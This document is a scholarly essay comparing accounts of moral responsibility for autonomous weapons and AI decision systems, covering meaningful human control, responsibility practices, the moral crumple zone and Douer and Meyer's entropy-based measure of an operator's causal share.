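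They reject Roorda's assumption that current practices will be enough. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to consider before releasing an autonomous weapon, including how its accuracy compares with that of human-operated weapons, whether it can comply with the law on the particular battlefield, whether staff could shut it down immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure can require a general to make these judgments without ensuring that the general is able to make them.

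Noorman and Johnson have a good reply, because they never claimed that a written duty was enough without the means to carry it out. They also had no reason to share Roorda's confidence in existing procedures, since they regarded the practices around drones as unsettled. Noorman's revised encyclopedia entry includes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same injustice. But to call the blame misplaced, Noorman needs a standard from outside the practice, and guidance control is a serious candidate.

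### The programmers and the commanders

One case in the 2018 article allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. Nobody in the case intends to misuse the autonomous weapon. Its programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training or experience with it.

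Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. The programmers have the knowledge and the commanders have the sense of responsibility, but tracing requires both in the same person. It is not enough that the organisation as a whole has both. Their remedy is to give at least one of the two groups what it lacks, most obviously by teaching commanders what the weapon can and cannot do. New liability rules would not be enough, because commanders can know that they will answer for the weapon and still not understand it.

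Noorman and Johnson did not discuss this case, but their method suggests a different diagnosis. They would ask who was supposed to train the commanders and tell them about the weapon's limits, and who approved the weapon before that had happened. They would see the programmers' belief that the rest is the commanders' business as a product of the expectations around them. The remedy would be to change those expectations, for instance by making programmers responsible for disclosing known limits and by forbidding deployment until the commanders show that they understand those limits.

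The approaches differ most over the programmers. Noorman and Johnson hold that people can have a duty they do not feel, provided that others established it and could reasonably expect them to know of it. If the programmers had such a duty to pass on what they knew, their indifference is a failing and does not excuse them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the same indifference as part of the reason nobody is responsible.

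Their own theory arguably supports a harsher verdict. Under their definition of tracing, it is enough for a person to be "in the position to understand" that others may hold them responsible, and most weapons programmers are surely in that position. Their pilot was also responsible for failing to check the system beforehand, and a commander who never asked about the weapon's limits seems similarly responsible. The gap is clearest where the programmers had good reason to think someone else would deal with the matter and the commanders could not have discovered their own ignorance. Oimann's objection still applies even where there is no gap, because blaming someone for failing to pass on a warning is different from blaming them for a particular death.

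In practice the two remedies are largely the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers must work on the machine, its surroundings, and social and institutional practices. For a car with assisted cruise control, they ask which tasks the computer should do, and they look to psychological research to learn whether drivers are able and motivated to do the rest. If drivers are not, better training and licensing may help. Noorman and Johnson also begin with the division of tasks and ask whether the human share is feasible, but they propose no comparable way of finding out. The 2018 article is stronger here because it offers a test that an established practice can fail. Its weakness is that one well-informed and willing person is enough to satisfy the tracing condition, which by itself specifies little about everyone else's duties.

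### Noorman's use of the theory

The theory's influence on Noorman is much easier to document than the reverse. In the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noorman gives meaningful human control several paragraphs, covering its origin in the debate on weapons, its two conditions, and the examples of the drunk driver and the wolves. Noorman adds that the wolf classifier might exist to warn a farmer, and that a wolf in a town without snow could pass for a husky. Giving the classifier a purpose makes it clearer than the original example does that a system tracks someone's reasons for wanting to distinguish wolves from huskies.

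Noorman places the theory in a discussion of how people assign responsibility, after a passage on the duties of computer professionals. A later article by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci links the theory to this discussion. It describes an "active responsibility gap", in which people fail to prevent harm because they are not sufficiently aware of their obligations, or not able or motivated to meet them. The programmers and commanders are an example. The article proposes closing such gaps by adjusting the whole chain of design, development and use, including the organisation that uses the system.

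Noorman begins the next subsection, "Responsibility as practice", by saying that the analysis of meaningful human control draws attention to the social function of responsibility. For example, a robotics company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to build safer robots, though Noorman adds that it may also look for ways to shift the blame. The long exposition of the theory doesn't prove that Noorman agrees with it, because an encyclopedia entry has to report important theories whether or not its author accepts them. The transition is more informative, because Noorman uses a theory about control to introduce the view that responsibility is a practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that practices are necessary, but they put the conditions for control first.

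### Whose reasons count

Later work on the theory has not clearly taken up Noorman's. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, cites neither Noorman nor Deborah Johnson, although the subject is close to theirs. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, wants engineers to consider everyone who influences an autonomous system, including operators, designers, regulators and society, and criticises a military framework that concentrates on the operator. For medical AI, Calvert says oversight arrangements must state whether doctors, hospitals or suppliers are ultimately responsible for a diagnosis. Noorman and Johnson had made similar demands for their hospital robot, but Calvert takes the point about distributed control from Merel Ekelhof's work on military decision-making.

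Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, does not cite them either, and refers to the encyclopedia's general entry on moral responsibility instead of Noorman's. But Kozlovski identifies a problem for which their work may be useful. To satisfy the tracking condition, a system has to find the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Often the reasons do not favour one option, and the options are not equally good either. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person chooses between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but it would be odd to say that they are exactly equal in value and the person might as well toss a coin. In such a case, even a system that tracked every relevant reason perfectly could not determine what to do.

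Kozlovski finds that three existing proposals do not solve this. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that systems should track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and not merely the reasons that motivate someone. Kozlovski doubts that this is always right, since a self-driving car should perhaps obey a gambler who wants to gamble away a child's college fund at a casino. Moreover, the reasons that fail to settle a choice are often normative ones. Another proposal sets moral limits in advance on where and how a system may operate, but hard choices can arise within those limits. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, so that a car can let its driver take the wheel and then take it back when safety requires. Kozlovski objects that such a ranking may impose a common measure where none exists.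 For example, an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages has to weigh justice against expediency, and cannot calculate the best answer.

The problem also affects tracing. If a program recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons equally permit giving it to another, the doctor who follows the recommendation has to explain the choice, and the first patient's age is not an adequate explanation. Kozlovski leaves solutions to future research but mentions some candidates, which do not include negotiation among the people concerned. A system could detect such cases and refer them to a person, designers could adopt a more precise standard or commit to one option, or the theory could rely less on reasons.

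There is a good case for adding it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system track human reasons but deliberately leave open whose, saying that this depends on the norms the system ought to follow. For cars, they rely on an institution to supply the answer. The car must obey traffic rules as society defines them through public authorities, and may ignore a driver's eccentric reading of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio likewise call the choice of reasons "a normative question on which reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree." Somebody has to settle such disagreements before an engineer can build the system. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman describes how people do this by negotiating what a technology should do and, along with that, who will answer for it. A hospital could agree publicly on a rule for choosing between patients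 with equally strong claims. The rule would not show that the chosen patient had the better claim, but the doctor could explain who adopted it and why, and patients could challenge it.

Practices might also help with a difficulty that Veluwenkamp raises. Some moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, hold that a good reason is a reason for anyone. If so, tracking good reasons does not connect a system to any particular person, and so cannot help to show who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that this is a real worry for any version of the theory that bases responsibility on tracking alone. But the duties of a role give reasons to particular people. A commander has a reason to check a weapon that a passer-by does not have, because an army has assigned the commander that duty. A consequentialist could reply that such duties matter only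 because assigning them has good results for everyone. Practices therefore do not refute the theories Veluwenkamp has in mind, but they give an engineer a way to say whose reasons a given part of the system should follow.

Negotiation cannot decide everything, because its outcome depends on who takes part. Officers, officials and manufacturers made most of the decisions about the use of American drones, with some pressure from the press, and the people living under the aircraft had little say. If the relevant reasons were only those the negotiators agreed to recognise, a weapon could satisfy the tracking condition without responding to the danger it posed to civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends, so their two conditions do not rule out such a weapon. An objection on the civilians' behalf has to come from the laws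 of war or from a moral theory that neither Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nor Noorman and Johnson provide.

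## How research on AI accountability used the work

Researchers who study AI accountability ask who has to explain and answer for what an automated system does, and what would make them do so. They use Noorman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mainly as a guide to earlier work, especially Helen Nissenbaum's. Nissenbaum argued in the 1990s that accountability was eroding as society came to depend on computers, and she identified four barriers to it. The first is the problem of many hands. The second is that people accept bugs as an unavoidable part of large programs, so nobody has to answer for any particular bug. The third is that people use the computer as a scapegoat. The fourth is that companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim, in long licence agreements, any accountability for its quality or performance.

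These barriers come from the way people organise work, write contracts and talk about computers, so people could remove them without changing the technology. They can arise even when a machine doesn't learn or choose its own targets. Nissenbaum wanted a "culture of accountability" in which everyone connected to an outcome has to answer for it, even if a malfunction has only wasted someone's time or inconvenienced them. Liability, by contrast, is about finding somebody to compensate the victim, and once that person has been found, the others may not have to answer for what happened.

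Noorman uses Nissenbaum's analysis as evidence that responsibility practices keep changing. The entry also includes an older case, in which a programmer released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, and it spread much faster than expected. Batya Friedman asked in 1990 whether this was negligent, given that hardly anyone had experience with such programs. Inexperience would not excuse the programmer today, because programmers know what worms do.

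Practices can also change for the worse. Noorman argues that where a culture of accountability is missing, responsibility may go to the wrong people, who become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Elish argues that the media and the public tend to blame pilots and maintenance workers for "human error" when the system, or decisions made higher up, had more to do with the accident. Matthias and Sparrow worried that there would be nobody to blame, but in Elish's cases people quickly blame the person nearest the machine.

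### Measuring the operator's share

Elish's diagnosis depends on the claim that the operator had little control, and engineers can try to measure that control. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to do so in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They distinguish an operator's "role responsibility", the duties for which the operator is accountable, from "causal responsibility", the operator's actual contribution to what happens. Their model measures only causal responsibility. Their main example is a weapon system that classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and an operator then decides whether to attack.

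The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a choice is to someone who has yet to learn it. An operator who always attacks has an entropy of zero, and one who attacks half the time in no predictable pattern has an entropy of one bit. If *Y* is the machine's classification, *X* the operator's choice and *Z* what the weapon finally does, the operator's share is

$$Resp(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)}=\frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}=\frac{H(X,Y)-H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

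The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known, and the denominator is the initial uncertainty. *X* can replace *Z* because the operator makes the final decision in this design. A share of 1 means the operator's choices are independent of the machine, and a share of 0 means the machine's output completely determines them.

Suppose the system examines 100 objects and labels 50 of them as targets. The operator attacks 45 of those 50, and 5 of the 50 that the system labelled harmless. The operator therefore attacks half the objects, so *H(X)* is 1 bit. Within each group the operator departs from the label one time in ten, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The operator's share is therefore about 47%. If the operator departed from the label only once in each group of 50, the share would be about 14%.

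Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is. With the numbers they chose, the operator's share falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero once the system is more than three times as good. The share can rise again if the operator and the designers have different values. For example, an operator who thinks a mistaken attack is far worse than the designers did has reason to trust the system's recommendations less, however accurate it is.

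They conclude that keeping a human "in the loop" does not by itself give anyone meaningful control. Their clearest example, borrowed from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, is an operator who sits in a closed room and presses a button to authorise an attack whenever a light comes on. The operator formally approves every attack but has no meaningful control over it.

### Testing the model

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments, which they describe in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Students at Tel Aviv University played factory quality inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective, with help from an automated classifier that showed a red or green light. Douer and Meyer varied how hard it was to tell the lengths apart and whether students had a strong classifier,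 which was right 87% of the time, or a weak one, which was right 69% of the time. They then applied the formula to the students' choices.

| Experiment | Inspector | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (60 students) | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| First | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| First | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| First | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
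| Second (30 students) | Weak | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Weak | Strong, but with many more false alarms | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was high, at 0.98, but it was based on only six averages and hides a large error. Weak inspectors with a strong classifier should have left nearly everything to it, but in both experiments they took on more than three times the predicted share. They overestimated their own ability, and their greater involvement made the decisions worse. In the first experiment, they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

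Because the measured share comes from the same formula as the predicted one, the experiments can test whether people behave as the model predicts, but not whether the formula measures responsibility. A questionnaire item on whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process" comes closer to that question. In the first experiment, weak inspectors with the strong classifier rated their own contribution at 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 7, but gave this statement 4.3. Douer and Meyer caution that the two ratings may not be comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if people think that someone can remain responsible for a process while contributing little to it.

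All of this took place in a laboratory, with a simple task and immediate feedback. Douer and Meyer demonstrate the model further in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), where they call their analysis an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

### What the number leaves out

Noorman and Johnson could use a measure of an operator's causal share. They require that a human supervisor be able to do the job, and a share near zero is good evidence that the supervisor cannot. Douer and Meyer suggest a similar use. They cite Elish and warn that wrongly treating operators as responsible may expose them to unjustified legal liability and lead them to blame themselves. An army or a court could compare an operator's formal duties with their causal share and look for a large mismatch.

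But the number does not capture what Noorman and Johnson mean by responsibility, because their account starts from people's duties. An operator with a duty to watch for a rare failure may almost never need to act. That operator's share would be tiny, but sleeping through the failure would still be a serious breach of duty. Douer and Meyer also find that, if one ignores time, an operator who must approve each attack has the same share as one who can only call it off. In Noorman and Johnson's terms these are different jobs, because in the second the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

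The formula also divides outcomes between an operator and a machine, while Noorman and Johnson divide duties among people. If the operator's share is 12%, they would ask who designed, tested and bought the classifier and who decided that its error rate was acceptable, rather than assign the other 88% to the machine. The operator's share can therefore shrink without reducing overall human responsibility. Douer and Meyer think that better machines will force a choice between systems that run without an operator and limits on automation. That choice matters less for responsibility if people other than the operator can be held accountable for the system.

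Another difficulty is that the formula measures how independent the operator's choices are of the machine, whether or not the operator has any reason for them. An operator who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, and one who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would have a share of zero. The formula also gives an average over many cases. Douer and Meyer say that it does not assess a person's responsibility for a single past event, which an inquiry into a death usually has to settle.

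Douer and Meyer's citations reflect this distance. In the 2018 paper, they cite Noorman and Johnson's article on negotiating autonomy and Noorman's article on responsibility practices only in a block of eleven references, supporting a sentence about debates that led to calls to restrict or ban autonomous weapons. In the 2019 paper, they list both articles among the requests for restrictions or a ban. This is misleading, since Johnson and Noorman describe prohibition as other people's proposal and direct their own advice at those who develop and use the technology. Douer and Meyer use Noorman's work more substantively only once, for the claim that causal responsibility requires the ability to control a system. That is the part of Noorman's work closest to the traditional view, and they do not take up the argument about practices. They misrepresent Johnson more seriously in the 2018 paper,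 where they cite *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* in support of an "inevitable" responsibility gap, although Johnson wrote the article to deny that the gap is inevitable.

### Similar ideas without a citation

Other work on accountability resembles Noorman and Johnson's without drawing on it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked two groups of 200 people about bail decisions based on real cases from Florida. An AI program or a human advised the judge in one study and made the decision in the other. Participants rated how far they agreed, for example, that the program had the task of protecting the defendant's rights or that it deserved blame for a new offence. They assigned more duties to humans than to programs, but blamed the two about equally and expected both to justify themselves.

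Lima and colleagues do not cite Noorman or Deborah Johnson. They use the phrase "responsibility practices", and credit the view that moral institutions are flexible enough to cope with AI to Tigard and to Köhler and colleagues. Their results still bear on Noorman and Johnson's position, because participants kept the forward-looking duties mostly with people, as Noorman and Johnson recommend, but did not reserve blame for people. Someone who wants responsibility to stay with humans would have to argue against the way participants assigned blame.

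Trystan Goetze's 2023 article *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, is closer in content. Goetze argues that rules imposed from above are at best a partial solution, and that computing also needs informal norms under which practitioners take responsibility for what their systems do. Goetze compares this to how parents apologise for a child's bad behaviour and try to put things right, even when they could not have controlled or predicted it. In Goetze's view, developers and the institutions that use a system should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and fix them, and should replace the system if nobody can explain its decisions.

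The article doesn't mention Noorman or Johnson. It relies on Nissenbaum, Don Gotterbarn and John Ladd, all of whom Noorman also discusses, and these shared sources are enough to explain the resemblance. Goetze also bases the duty on something different, the close connection between practitioners and what they make, which Goetze calls "moral entanglement". Developers would therefore have the duty even if their profession had never agreed to recognise it.

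### When the negotiators are unequal

That difference matters because Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* treats responsibility as the outcome of negotiation, and the parties to a negotiation are rarely equal. An employer can write a job description that makes operators answer for a machine they did not choose. A software company writes its own licence, and most customers can only accept it or go without the product. When a public agency automates its decisions, the power to decide moves from the officials whom citizens meet to managers and computer experts. Strong parties can use these arrangements to push responsibility onto weak ones, and if whatever the parties settle on is correct, then the pilot in Elish's crumple zone is to blame.

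Noorman can reply that one discovers this by studying the negotiation. The article presents responsibility practices as a conceptual tool for examining negotiations, and the joint recommendations include asking why a practice has taken the form it has. After a drone accident, an investigator who followed this advice would look beyond the operator's mistake and ask who decided how many aircraft one person should watch, and who wrote the rule that made that person answerable for all of them. Someone who believed that the technology itself had created the problem would have no reason to ask. The reply is strong, but it depends on access to documents and people. Armed forces and companies can keep the relevant documents secret, and the weaker party may be the only one willing to talk.

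Exposing an unfair bargain doesn't explain why it is unfair. Johnson and Noorman provide part of a standard for judging this by requiring that people be given the means to carry out their duties. That requirement rests on the ordinary conditions of control, knowledge and freedom, which a powerful employer could not negotiate away, and it rules out the clearest abuses.

The three conditions are much less help where the weaker party has some control. A well-trained operator might be able to stop the machine at any time, but have a contract that makes the operator alone answer for every accident, while the company that sets the working hours answers for none. This operator meets all three conditions, but the arrangement is unfair. Nissenbaum's idea of accountability handles this case better, because if everyone connected to an accident has to answer for it, the company cannot escape its own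 accountability by adding to the operator's. Noorman reports this idea with apparent sympathy, and it fits the joint recommendations, which assign duties to buyers and managers as well as operators. But neither Nissenbaum's principle nor the recommendations settle how much each party should answer for, or who should be able to demand an answer on behalf of people who had no part in the negotiation.
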